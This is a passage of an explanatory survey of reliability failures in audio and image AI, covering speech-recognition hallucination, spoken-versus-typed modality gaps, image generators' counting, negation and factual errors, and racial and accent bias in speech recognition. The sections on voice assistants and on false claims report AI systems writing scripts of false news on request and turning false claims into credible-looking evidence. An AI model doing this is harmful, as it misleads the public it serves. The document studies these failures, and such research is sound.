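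WhisperX, a simpler alternative, uses a separate voice detector to find the speech in a recording and transcribes only those parts. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's tests, it invented text for 5.24% of non-speech recordings on average, close to the 4.09% for the gated method with large-v3. It also had a lower word error rate on clear English (2.67% against 6.17%) and rejected no real speech. A separate voice detector therefore seems the better choice for most products, unless running a second program is impractical.

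The decoder writes the invented text, but part of the cause seems to lie in how the encoder represents the sound. Aparin and colleagues could predict fairly well from the encoder's numbers alone which sounds would lead to invented text, and they reduced it by changing those numbers.

Comparing rates between papers is risky because the researchers count differently. For sounds from the FSD50K collection, Whisper large-v3's rate before any correction is 21% in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's paper, 74% in Aparin and colleagues' and 90% in Zolkepli's. The first group discards text whenever the probability of no speech is high, the second only if the model's confidence in the words is also low, and Zolkepli apparently applies no filter. They also selected different sounds from the collection. The 21% should be treated with more caution because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report exactly the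 same figure, 21.35%, for the small version of Whisper.

### Does a spoken question get a worse answer?

Even when someone does speak and the system recognises every word, the answer may be worse than the answer to the same question in writing. Researchers measure this as a modality gap:

gap = score with typed questions − score with spoken questions

Audio LLMs usually do worse on spoken questions than on typed ones. In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used two training methods to turn each of four open text LLMs into audio LLMs. On spoken questions, the eight resulting models scored 25% lower on average than the original LLMs did on typed ones. Training on speech lowered scores even on typed questions, by 8.79%. The other 16.46% was the gap between typed and spoken questions in the same model.

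Chains of separate modules did better than audio LLMs. On a benchmark cited by Xiang and colleagues, the speech recognizer Whisper followed by a Llama model scored 79.06, while LLaMA-Omni, an audio LLM built on the same model family, scored 37.51.

The gap is smaller in some later results but has not disappeared. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) found lower scores for speech than for text in all four audio LLMs it tested, on both of its benchmarks. In *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged 85.67% on two sets of typed questions, and its audio version averaged 78.87% when the same questions were spoken. The paper also describes a training method that brought Qwen2.5-Omni, an open audio LLM, to 76.84% for speech and 78.56% for text, a gap of less than two points.

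Harder questions can widen the gap between a model's performance on spoken and written questions. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) reports an average gap of 3.1% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni on ordinary benchmarks and 19.7% on mathematics. The paper's own model, which is designed to make the speech input resemble text before it reaches the LLM, had a gap of 3.5% on high-school mathematics, compared with 18.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni. This suggests that much of the gap comes from the form in which the LLM receives the speech, rather than from a lasting inability to reason about spoken questions.

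### Keeping track of who said what

Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, think the gap has a narrower cause. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal 1,000 questions from four tasks, both as text and in a synthetic voice. One task, "web of lies", presents a chain of statements such as "Alexis tells the truth. Shenna says Alexis tells the truth", and asks whether the last person is truthful. Qwen got 86.8% of the typed versions right and Phi 91.6%, but on the spoken versions they got 52.8% and 50.8%, about what guessing would achieve.

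This task accounts for about 78% of Phi's overall gap of 13.1 points and more than all of Qwen's gap of 7.1 points, because Qwen did slightly better with speech on the other three tasks combined.

Hsu and colleagues propose that an audio LLM compresses sound in a way that keeps the general meaning but blurs who made which claim. Misheard names can't be the main problem, because when the researchers replaced every name in the typed questions with a random string, Qwen's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. They then told the models to list the people, write down each claim and work through the claims in order. On spoken questions, this raised Qwen's accuracy by 16.4 points and Phi's by 24.4, even when a model wrote "Cass" for "Ka". The longer output roughly tripled the delay, which is a drawback in conversation.

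The claim that the gap comes mostly from one task looks weaker when the models work step by step on all four tasks. The table gives the gap in percentage points, calculated from Hsu and colleagues' results. A negative number means speech did better.

| Task | Qwen, direct answer | Phi, direct answer | Qwen, in steps | Phi, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of adjectives | −1.2 | 5.2 | 20.8 | 22.4 |
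| Following directions | −5.2 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 15.6 |
| Plausible sports statements | 0.8 | 7.6 | 16.0 | 9.6 |
| Web of lies | 34.0 | 40.8 | 26.4 | 12.0 |
| All four | 7.1 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 14.9 |

When the models answered directly, they were not very good at the first three tasks, whether the questions were typed or spoken. Qwen, for example, scored 52.8% on typed directions, where guessing gives 50%, so switching to speech could not lower its score much. When the models were told to work in steps, their typed scores improved and gaps between typed and spoken scores appeared on the other tasks as well. "Web of lies" is still a striking failure, but it seems to be the first task to show the gap, not the only one.

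Phi's results may also have a simpler cause. It reasoned step by step when these questions came as text, but answered 97% of the spoken ones without any reasoning. Its training on speech may have taught it to keep replies short, regardless of any effect on the links between names and claims.

Recall of single facts may suffer too. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, studied SpiritLM, a model that handles both text and speech, with prompts such as "The capital of Italy is". They added noise to the model's representation of the subject, here Italy, and then restored one internal component at a time to see how far the probability of the right answer recovered:

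indirect effect = P(answer, component restored) − P(answer, subject corrupted)

When SpiritLM received text, restoring components around the subject had strong effects, much as in the text LLM it was built on. With speech, the effects appeared in similar places but were much weaker. This result comes from one model and may not apply to the many newer audio LLMs that, unlike SpiritLM, don't split speech into discrete units.

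An audio LLM in a product also receives text, such as earlier messages or search results, and this text can contradict what the speaker says. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) found that both commercial and open models tended to follow the text when the two conflicted, even when instructed to follow the audio. A user who corrects a date aloud might therefore get an answer based on the old date in the chat.

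### Talking, typing and dictation

A chain avoids some of these problems because its LLM receives text. But people don't speak the way they write, and the differences remain in a transcript. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, measured how this affects the answers. They had an LLM rewrite written questions as someone might say them, and also imitated dictation tools that use AI to tidy up speech. For comparison, they added typical keyboard errors to the same questions. Five open models answered the different versions.

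On arithmetic and programming problems, where a model has to construct the answer, models scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower on the spoken versions than on the mistyped ones. On two multiple-choice tests there was no difference. Hu and colleagues gave their models only text, so they measured how much spoken phrasing lowered scores, while the studies of audio LLMs mostly measured how much scores fell when models took in speech as sound. Their findings therefore don't necessarily conflict with the multiple-choice results for GPT-4o-mini.

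Much of the gap of 6 to 7 points comes from the dictation tools. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, conversational phrasing lowered accuracy by 5.7 points and the phrasing of a prepared talk lowered it by 2.6. A tool that compressed the request into concise textbook language lowered it by 26.3. Without that tool, the average gap between speaking and typing on this test shrinks from 6.6 points to about 3. Speaking in careful sentences lowers accuracy hardly more than making typing errors, which lowers it by 2.4 points on average.

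Compression hurts performance so much partly because it can change a question's meaning. Across all six tests, the relative performance loss fell from 24.1% to 14.9% when Hu and colleagues counted only the questions that an LLM judge considered unchanged in meaning. More generally, the loss depended on how many of a question's original tokens remained, and compression kept only 52.1%. Adding "um" and "like" to a written question lowered accuracy, but deleting them from a conversational transcript did not restore any of it.

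Letting the model reason before it answered didn't solve the problem either. In a small test with Qwen3-8B, reasoning reduced the loss caused by neighbouring-key typos from 6.8 points to 1.8, but the loss caused by conversational phrasing fell only from 6.4 to 5.5. The loss caused by compression grew from 27.0 points to 33.5, since the model can't recover details that the dictation tool has removed.

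These models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying the numbers to the much stronger models behind commercial assistants. Their transcripts also lack the errors that a speech recogniser makes with real voices, so speech could weaken answers more in practice than it did in these tests. The advice to developers of dictation tools is still sensible: they can remove hesitations if necessary but should leave the structure of the request alone.

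### False news from three voice assistants

Almost none of this research covers the products that people talk to. One exception is *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), an audit published in February 2026 by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. *Risky AI* tested ChatGPT Voice, Google's Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ on 20 false claims about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation. Each assistant received 60 prompts, three for each claim: an innocent question about whether it was true, a leading question that assumed it was, and a malign request for a script presenting it as fact. ChatGPT repeated the false claim in 13 of its 60 answers, Gemini in 14 and Alexa+ in none.

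The audit gives inconsistent failure rates for the malign prompts. Its opening paragraph gives 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, but the results further down swap the two figures. Each assistant received 20 malign prompts, so one failed 9 times and the other 10. Either order is compatible with the totals of 13 and 14, so the totals don't show which version is right.

The most useful figure doesn't depend on the order. In both versions, 19 of the 27 false claims followed malign prompts. The other 8 came from the 80 innocent and leading prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini, a rate of 10%, which is closer to what a sincere user might encounter with claims of this kind. The 19 scripts are a different kind of failure, because the user asked for a falsehood and the assistant supplied it. They are better evidence of how easily someone could misuse the assistants than of how often the assistants mislead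 people who want the truth.

The test is too small to rank ChatGPT and Gemini, which differed by only one answer. If the 60 prompts were independent, ChatGPT's long-run error rate on similar prompts could be from about 13% to 34%. Alexa+'s perfect score is very unlikely to be luck, but its true error rate could be as high as 5%. The uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest, because the 60 prompts covered only 20 claims. The audit also didn't include typed versions of the prompts, so it can't show whether speech made any of the assistants less reliable. Its ChatGPT results predate the launch of GPT-Live.

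When asked about Alexa+'s result, Amazon pointed to guardrails throughout the product and to its partnerships with news organizations, including the Associated Press, Reuters, The New York Times and more than 200 local newspapers. The audit never compared the same assistant with and without access to accurate news, so it didn't test whether such access can prevent false claims, although NewsGuard reports this as a finding in its subtitle. Blachez and colleagues note that the companies disclose too little about their systems to explain the differences.

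Access to news could well help with innocent and leading questions, where the assistant has to find out that a claim is false. It explains the result on malign prompts less convincingly, because an assistant could have the correct facts and still write the script. Refusing such requests depends more on guardrails. An assistant that refused everything would also have scored zero, because the audit counts a refusal as a success. Blachez and colleagues report that Alexa+ often explained why a claim was false, which suggests it did more than refuse, but they don't say how often. Amazon could separate the effect of news access from that of guardrails by running the same 60 prompts with the news sources switched off.

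## Generated pictures that contradict the prompt or the facts

A chatbot or voice assistant can decline to answer, but an image generator nearly always produces a picture, even when the picture is likely to be wrong. A user who asks for twenty cream pitchers will get many pitchers, but rarely exactly twenty. This is a faithfulness error. A picture that follows its prompt can still contain a factuality error.

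### Why generators miscount

In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) kept the starting noise fixed and changed only the number in the prompt. They tested five open generators, and people who had not seen the prompts counted the objects in 3,088 of the pictures.

When prompts asked for between two and eight objects, the larger number produced more objects in 80% to 99% of the pairs whose counts differed. Between 12 and 25, this fell to 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 47% for FLUX.1-dev. A rate of 50% would mean that the number had no consistent effect. Qwen-Image (78%) and a small FLUX.2 model (73%) still tended to produce more objects when the number was larger.

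*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes counting errors to the starting noise, which it found determines the layout regardless of the number requested. Larger models and more training data did not help. Yue and Vance's results partly support this. In Stable Diffusion, the coarse structure of the noise fixed the composition of a large crowd but not its size. Replacing only the fine grain of the noise changed the count about two-thirds as much as changing the requested number did. When they started from a noisy grid with the right number of objects, the model drew the requested count in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. The image network can evidently draw large crowds if something else supplies the layout.

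Counting errors also stem partly from how image generators process the number word. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces signals inside an image model, found that "five apples" activated a mix of neighbouring numbers instead of a distinct five. The model could distinguish more from fewer but did not represent exact values precisely.

Commercial image generators also miscount. *NumBench* (2026) reports that a request for 51 raccoons often yields far fewer, and that prompts for two kinds of object can produce objects that are merged or mixed. In *FineGRAIN* (2025), where people judged 27 kinds of failure separately, all five models failed completely when asked for specific counts of multiple objects.

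### Misplaced colours, ignored negatives and misspelled labels

A prompt for a brown dog and a black cat contains the same words as one for a black dog and a brown cat. Many generators use CLIP, a text encoder trained to match whole captions with pictures. CLIP can often find the right match without encoding which colour belongs to which animal, so the numbers it gives the image generator may not preserve the pairing well. In some generators, CLIP also cuts off prompts after 77 tokens.

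Scores generally fall as prompts name more objects. In *SANEval* (2026), the colour score of Google's Nano Banana fell from 0.67 for prompts with one object to 0.39 for prompts with more than ten. The shape score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 fell from 0.41 to 0.10. The model has little to mix up when a prompt names only one object, so its low starting score suggests that it also has trouble drawing the shapes themselves.

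Image generators probably mishandle negation partly because their training captions describe what a picture contains and seldom what it lacks. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, gave eleven models 4,800 prompts and collected 211,200 pictures. The pictures were correct 85.0% of the time when the prompt requested one colour, as in "a red cup", but only 31.3% of the time when it forbade one, as in "a non-red cup". A generator that drew the cup properly but chose at random from the test's ten colours would avoid red about 90% of the time, so naming a colour seems to make generators more likely to use it, even when the prompt forbids it. Across all categories, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had forbidden in 41.5% of failed statements.

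A better text encoder may not be enough to make an image generator handle negation correctly. When Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an encoder designed to recognise negation, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two versions ran with different settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Still, an encoder that distinguishes "red" from "not red" helps only if the image network has learned to use that distinction.

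Spelling depends on both the encoder and the image network. The encoder receives tokens instead of letters, so it may convey a label's meaning better than its spelling, and the image network must then draw each letter as a small, exact shape. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tested generators on 1,300 illustrations from natural-science papers, and a label with one wrong letter received no credit. GPT-Image-2 scored 0.81 for the objects required by the prompt but 0.39 for the labels, and Nano Banana Pro scored 0.77 and 0.33.

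The same test measured unrequested additions. About 52% of the text and 23% of the objects in GPT-Image-2's illustrations matched neither the prompt nor the original figure. Such additions probably come from learned associations, as in Kasaei and Rohban's example of the prompt "a horse" always producing a horse with a rider. An addition can still be accurate, since a correct extra label on a diagram of a cell would count against the generator if the original figure didn't have it.

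### Three ways to check a picture

GenEval, a widely used test from 2023 with 553 prompts, relies on an object detector to find the requested objects. It uses CLIP to identify their colours and a program to compare the positions of the boxes the detector draws around them. At its release, its results matched people's judgements on 83% of pictures.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, checked GenEval again with 23,226 human judgements. GenEval gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, a score of 75.4%, but people accepted 93.1% of the pictures, and 96.7% with longer, rewritten prompts. GenEval is therefore saturated, meaning that the best generators have almost no room left to improve on it. Its detector was trained on a fixed collection of photographs, in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, and it failed to recognise a table in a newer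 generator's picture. It can also reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the boxes it draws around the two objects overlap. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of 227 pictures failed by GenEval's evaluator did satisfy the prompt, although this audit relied on another model instead of people.

Detectors also miss objects that are crowded together. In Yue and Vance's study, one detector found fewer objects when the FLUX.2 model was asked for 25 than when it was asked for 12, while people counted more. Scoring by average relative error can also mislead. For requests above ten, a generator that always drew sixteen objects would have an error of 27%, lower than the 38% of a simulated generator that loosely followed the requested number.

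Newer detectors do better. The combination that Elfatairy and colleagues used agreed with the majority of human raters slightly more closely (0.72, where 1 is full agreement) than individual raters did with one another (0.66). But if the software can't tell which of two objects is in front, the image passes by default when the prompt says "not in front of". This accounted for 55.5% of the passes on negated depth relations.

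The second method is to have a vision-language model, an LLM that also takes in pictures, answer questions about the generated picture. All eight models agreed less with people when the question was "Is the bench non-wooden?" instead of "Is the bench wooden?", and the largest drop was 0.19 on the same scale.

Counting and measuring are also hard for these judges. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) found in *GenOlympiad* that a judge agreed with people on only 68.4% of 117 hard questions when it answered directly. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the system first drew boxes or lines on the picture so that a program could count or measure. If the system can't place the lines, the test drops that picture. This happened more often with weaker generators, so their scores may be too high.

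A judge can be accurate overall and still miss many errors. In *KnowVis*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human annotators on 94.5% of questions but caught only 80% of the errors the annotators had found, and 74% in a second run with the same settings. Judges may also fail to relate what a picture shows to relevant facts. *AnachroBench* (2026) tested vision-language models on historical photographs with objects from the wrong period inserted. Many models, especially open ones, did much worse on the altered photographs when they had to relate the objects to the historical setting.

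Human raters are the usual standard for both methods, but they also make mistakes. In Yue and Vance's study, the first two people to count a generated crowd agreed on 50% to 82% of pictures, depending on the set. Raters need no training to judge whether a cup is red, but to mark a lens diagram they need either some knowledge of optics or an answer key.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests use harder prompts and often require everything in a picture to be right. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is included in the table, tested ten generators on infographics.

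| Source | Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | 800 prompts with up to ten elements, a subset of them rated by people | Every element is right | Best of eight models: 35.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | 801 prompts chosen for difficulty | Every hard requirement is met | Nano Banana Pro 23.9%, GPT-Image-2.5 14.9%, Nano Banana 2 12.4%, GPT-Image-2 10.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 600 infographics | Every check passes | Nano Banana Pro 49% |

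Hu and colleagues looked for prompts that defeat current models, such as a request for 23 dice that add up to 131, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary requests fail. They also cite two easier tests. GPT-Image-2 scored 74.6% on GenExam, and Nano Banana Pro scored 53.7% on MathGen, a mathematical test.

Small errors add up in the infographics. Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of individual checks, and each infographic had about nine. If errors were independent, about 40% of its infographics would be entirely correct (0.9 to the power of 8.8). The actual figure was 49%, which means that errors cluster somewhat, but about half of the infographics still had at least one error. Across the models, the main weakness was missing data, with a completeness score of 0.21.

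Part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the score on Hu and colleagues' test rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. On tasks that need a hidden calculation, such as the dice, it rose from 6.5% to 55.8%. On spatial tasks it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%, which suggests that the image model itself limits performance there. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code for a web page instead of generating a picture directly, scored 40.5%, but its pictures were less attractive than the best generators'.

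On facts about the world, such as national flags and time differences between countries, Nano Banana 2 scored 13.9%, Nano Banana Pro 10.5% and GPT-Image-2 5.4%. Search can supply some of the missing knowledge. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) found that reference pictures from the web helped Nano Banana Pro draw the details of real things better, but Qwen-Image sometimes drew them wrong even when it had the correct information.

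The broadest evidence on historical scenes comes from *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025), which used three older open models to make 30,000 pictures from prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 18th century". The pictures included headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. An LLM listed the likely anachronisms for each prompt, and three vision-language models voted on whether each one appeared. The method can therefore miss any anachronism the LLM didn't list, such as a subtly wrong uniform.

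### A diagram that obeys its prompt and is false

Suppose a teacher asks an image generator for "a labelled diagram of a convex lens with a focal length of 10 cm, a candle 30 cm to its left, and the image of the candle on its right". The generator draws all of this neatly, but it shows the image upright and as tall as the candle, when it should be inverted and half as tall.

The prompt doesn't say where the image belongs, but the lens equation does:

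1/10 = 1/30 + 1/d, so d = 15 cm

The image should be 15 cm from the lens, upside down, and 15/30, or half, the height of the candle.

| Check | Where the answer comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lens, the candle and its image are present | Prompt | Pass |
| The candle is on the left and its image on the right | Prompt | Pass |
| The labels are spelled correctly and in the right places | Prompt | Pass |
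| The image is upside down | Optics | Fail |
| The image is half as tall as the candle | Optics | Fail |

This diagram would get full marks on a test of prompt-following. The teacher might excuse a wrong distance in a rough sketch, but students would learn something false from an upright image.

Yu and colleagues built their benchmark around such unstated rules. It has 1,622 prompts on specific points of knowledge in science, mathematics and human society, and a second set of more open-ended prompts. Nano Banana 2 did best. The generators usually drew the right objects but had more trouble with the relations between them, and with arrows and labels. Midjourney V7 made attractive pictures but scored poorly on knowledge, so a polished diagram may still be wrong.

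A rewriter could add "upside down and half as tall" to the teacher's prompt, so that the image generator would only have to follow instructions, without needing to know the fact. Yu and colleagues tried this with 240 of their prompts, and the share of correct pictures rose from 27.1% to 40.8%. Missing or unused knowledge therefore explains some of the failures, but most pictures were still wrong even when the prompt supplied the facts. The rewritten prompts also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't show exactly how many failures came from not knowing a fact and how many from not being able to draw it.

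### Whether a picture asserts anything

The lens diagram misleads only if someone presents it as an account of how lenses work. It could also decorate the cover of a novel or appear in an exam that asks students to find the mistake. People can use a picture to show a scene without claiming that the scene is real. One prompt in Hu and colleagues' test asks for a football team celebrating the lowest score, and a generator that draws this is working correctly.

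A picture can be false if its caption or the user's request turns it into a claim. If a student asks a chatbot how a lens forms an image and gets a diagram that wrongly shows the image upright, the answer is as wrong as if the chatbot had written "the image is upright".

The form of a picture can also imply a claim. A realistic photograph suggests a camera was present, and a newspaper page suggests a newsroom published the story. Ye, Li and colleagues found in *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026) that GPT-Image-2 identified every false claim in their test as false when asked, yet turned 77% of them into credible-looking evidence on request. Stable Diffusion XL drew 93% of its 17th-century scenes as engravings, although that style wasn't requested, and a viewer might mistake them for sources from the period.

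Usually only some of the details in a picture are meant as fact. In a lens diagram, the rays and the image are meant to be accurate, but the candle can be any colour. To measure factual errors, a tester therefore has to specify what the picture is for and which details its viewers will take as true.

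## Speech recognition that works less well for some speakers

Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some people than with others. The best-known measurement, now dated, is in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020). The researchers ran 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the US through recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. It was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

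The size of this gap depends on how it is measured. The difference is 16 percentage points, and the ratio is about 1.8. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, then 23% of clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of clips of white speakers had useless transcripts, a ratio of about 14. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares AI incidents with what companies disclose, lists the finding as a risk that the five companies did not disclose before or after the finding was published.

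### Pronunciation, grammar or the microphone

Recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which related sounds to words, with a language model, which estimated the words likely to come next. Koenecke and colleagues looked for the fault in three steps:

1. They checked the vocabulary. For both groups, 98% to 99% of the spoken words appeared somewhere in the systems' transcripts, so unknown words couldn't explain the gap.
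2. They tested public language models such as GPT-2, which on average found the Black speakers' words slightly easier to predict.
3. They compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". Error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers (13% against 7% for Microsoft, the most accurate system).

They concluded that the acoustic models were mainly at fault, probably because developers had trained them on too little speech from Black speakers.

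The third step leaves room for doubt because a phrase that white speakers also used can't contain grammar found only in African American English, so the test would miss any errors that such grammar causes. "He a pastor" was much harder for GPT-2 to predict than "he's a pastor", which suggests that grammar could matter. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested the effect of grammar with five recognition models and 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. The word error rate of the whole utterance rose more when speakers left out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", than when they shortened a word, as in "tes'" for "test". The shortening mainly affected recognition of that one word. Larger models made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

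Some of the grammar effect may come from how errors are counted. If a recogniser writes "she is happy" for "she happy", the meaning is the same, but one inserted word in a two-word utterance gives an error rate of 50%.

The matched phrases also came from the same interviews as the rest of the data, so the test controlled for wording but not for recording quality. The interviews in Princeville, North Carolina, one of the sites with Black speakers, were recorded on cassette tape. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) found that Whisper got 56% of words wrong in those interviews, but only 29.31% in 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town in a professionally made documentary. The documentary figure is close to the 25% to 27% for two sites in Georgia with digital recordings. People may speak more carefully in a film,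 so the comparison is rough, but the tape probably accounts for much of Princeville's extra error.

Differences in recording equipment can't account for the whole gap between Black and white speakers reported in 2020. Interviewers in Washington, DC and Rochester, New York both used digital equipment in 2016, yet the median error rate was 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester. The Rochester rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. Features of African American English were nearly twice as frequent in the Washington clips as in the Rochester ones.

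A fairer comparison uses people from one region and recordings of consistent quality. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this in the Pacific Northwest of the US, with four speakers from each of four groups reading word lists. The groups included the Yakama, a Native American people in Washington State, and ChicanX speakers, who are of Mexican descent.

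| Speakers | Apple | Amazon | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 24% | 9% | 26% | 21% |
| White | 14% | 7% | 16% | 21% |
| ChicanX | 24% | 13% | 21% | 35% |
| Yakama | 24% | 12% | 23% | 23% |

Scott and colleagues published the audit in 2025 but tested the systems in 2022, so the figures don't describe current products. IBM's system had no gap between African American and white speakers. With four people in a group, one speaker who is hard to recognise can shift the average considerably.

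The paper attributes the gaps largely to vowels, such as whether a speaker pronounces "pin" and "pen" alike, but its counts offer little support for this. The three pronunciation features with published counts coincided with only 13 of Apple's 1,854 errors for African American speakers. Even so, pronunciation may well be the main cause.

In *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026) compare groups of speakers only within the same dataset, because differences between datasets may affect error rates more than the speakers' characteristics do. This seems a sensible rule for the whole field.

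### Nine recognisers of three designs

Ginjala and colleagues made such comparisons for nine open models, using about 43,000 recordings. About 26,470 came from Fair-Speech, a collection in which people in the US all read the same sentences, so differences in wording can't affect the results. Most of the rest came from Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection with information on accents. The models cover all three generations of recogniser: Wav2Vec2, which has no language model; three versions of Whisper; and five LLM-based models.

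The paper's main measure of fairness is a ratio:

ratio = error rate of the worst-served group / error rate of the best-served group

The table gives word error rates on Fair-Speech. The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is a ratio comparing Black speakers with white speakers only. A ratio of 1 means equal accuracy.

| Model | Black speakers | White speakers | Best-served group | Worst ÷ best | Black ÷ white |
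|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 41.59% | 26.25% | White | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Whisper-small | 18.57% | 10.48% | Asian | 4.04 | 1.77 |
| Whisper-medium | 12.42% | 9.85% | Asian | 3.28 | 1.26 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | Asian | 3.13 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.01% | 3.00% | White | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | White | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.65% | 4.90% | Asian | 3.47 | 2.38 |
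| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.41% | 9.96% | Asian | 2.53 | 1.35 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.09% | 7.57% | Pacific Islander | 2.28 | 1.60 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups in all nine models. The difference from white speakers was statistically clear in every model except Whisper-large-v3.

Ginjala and colleagues did not find the LLM-based recognisers less fair than Whisper. The ratio of worst to best group ran from 2.28 to 3.68 for the LLM-based models and from 3.13 to 4.04 for Whisper. They had expected the LLM-based models to be less fair because LLMs learn mostly from standard written English and might change other varieties of English into it.

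But that conclusion depends on the measure. In the last column, Canary and both Qwen models have wider gaps than any version of Whisper. Whisper did surprisingly badly with white speakers and was most accurate for Asian speakers, so its high ratios of worst to best don't reflect a large gap between Black and white speakers. Qwen3-1.7B's error rate was 70% lower than Whisper-large-v3's for white speakers but only 18% lower for Black speakers.

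The LLM-based models didn't generally make recognition worse for Black speakers, but some of them helped white speakers far more. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the LLM because, as Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge, the models were trained on different recordings.

Other group differences were less consistent. On Fair-Speech, Qwen3-1.7B got 6.8% of words wrong for men and 3.1% for women, but on Common Voice its error rate was 8.0% for both. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) cites earlier work in which YouTube's captions were worse for women and a small version of Whisper was worse for men. People aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate with two versions of Whisper and the lowest with both Qwen models. Native English speakers had more errors than many people who learned English later, apparently because a larger share of the native speakers were Black or Native American.

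### A lower error rate with a wider gap

Qwen3-1.7B has the lowest error rate for Black speakers of any model in the table, at 8.45%. Its rate for white speakers is only 2.79%, so its relative gap is still one of the widest. Ginjala and colleagues describe this gap as the largest, but in their own figures the smaller Qwen model has a larger one, at 3.68.

Qwen3-1.7B makes about 85 errors per 1,000 words for Black speakers and 28 for white speakers. Whisper-large-v3 makes about 103 for Black speakers and 94 for white speakers. Whisper has the smaller ratio between the groups, mainly because it is worse for white speakers. A buyer who chose it for that ratio would get 18 more errors per 1,000 words for Black speakers and 66 more for white speakers.

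For someone dictating a message, the absolute error rate matters most, and Qwen is the better choice. The gap between groups matters more when software compares people. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates the quality of tutors' talk. It rated Black tutors higher than white tutors when it used human transcripts, but not when it used automatic ones. A recogniser that made fewer errors for everyone could still put Black tutors at a disadvantage if it improved much more for white tutors. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the error rate for each group and the relative gap.

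Neither figure reflects how much an error changes the meaning. Li and colleagues found that, of 766 utterances with error rates above 80%, 247 had transcripts that were still at least moderately similar in meaning to what the speaker had said. Word error rate can therefore exaggerate the harm to a conversation, but it can also hide harm. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found that measures based on meaning revealed biases that word error rate missed. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues warn that standard audits can mask harm to people with aphasia.

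### When an accent sets off invented text

Hallucination accounts for some of the unequal accuracy. On 511 Common Voice recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper's accuracy rose from the small version to the medium version and then fell.

| Version of Whisper | Word error rate | Inserted words | Error rate without insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
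| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

The error rate without insertions, shown in the last column, falls steadily. The largest version left out or replaced fewer of the speakers' words than the others, but it inserted so many extra words that its total error rate was the highest. Its insertion rate was 9.62%, ten times its rate for US accents (0.96%). None of the five LLM-based models had an insertion rate above 3.1% on the same recordings.

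The invented words are an example of both hallucination and bias, because they make the service worse for this group. Of the 495 inserted words, 43% belonged to repetitive loops. In one case, a sentence about an officer named Boyd became "the 1st day of" over and over. Another 48% were small function words, and 9% changed the content, as in the sea monkeys example.

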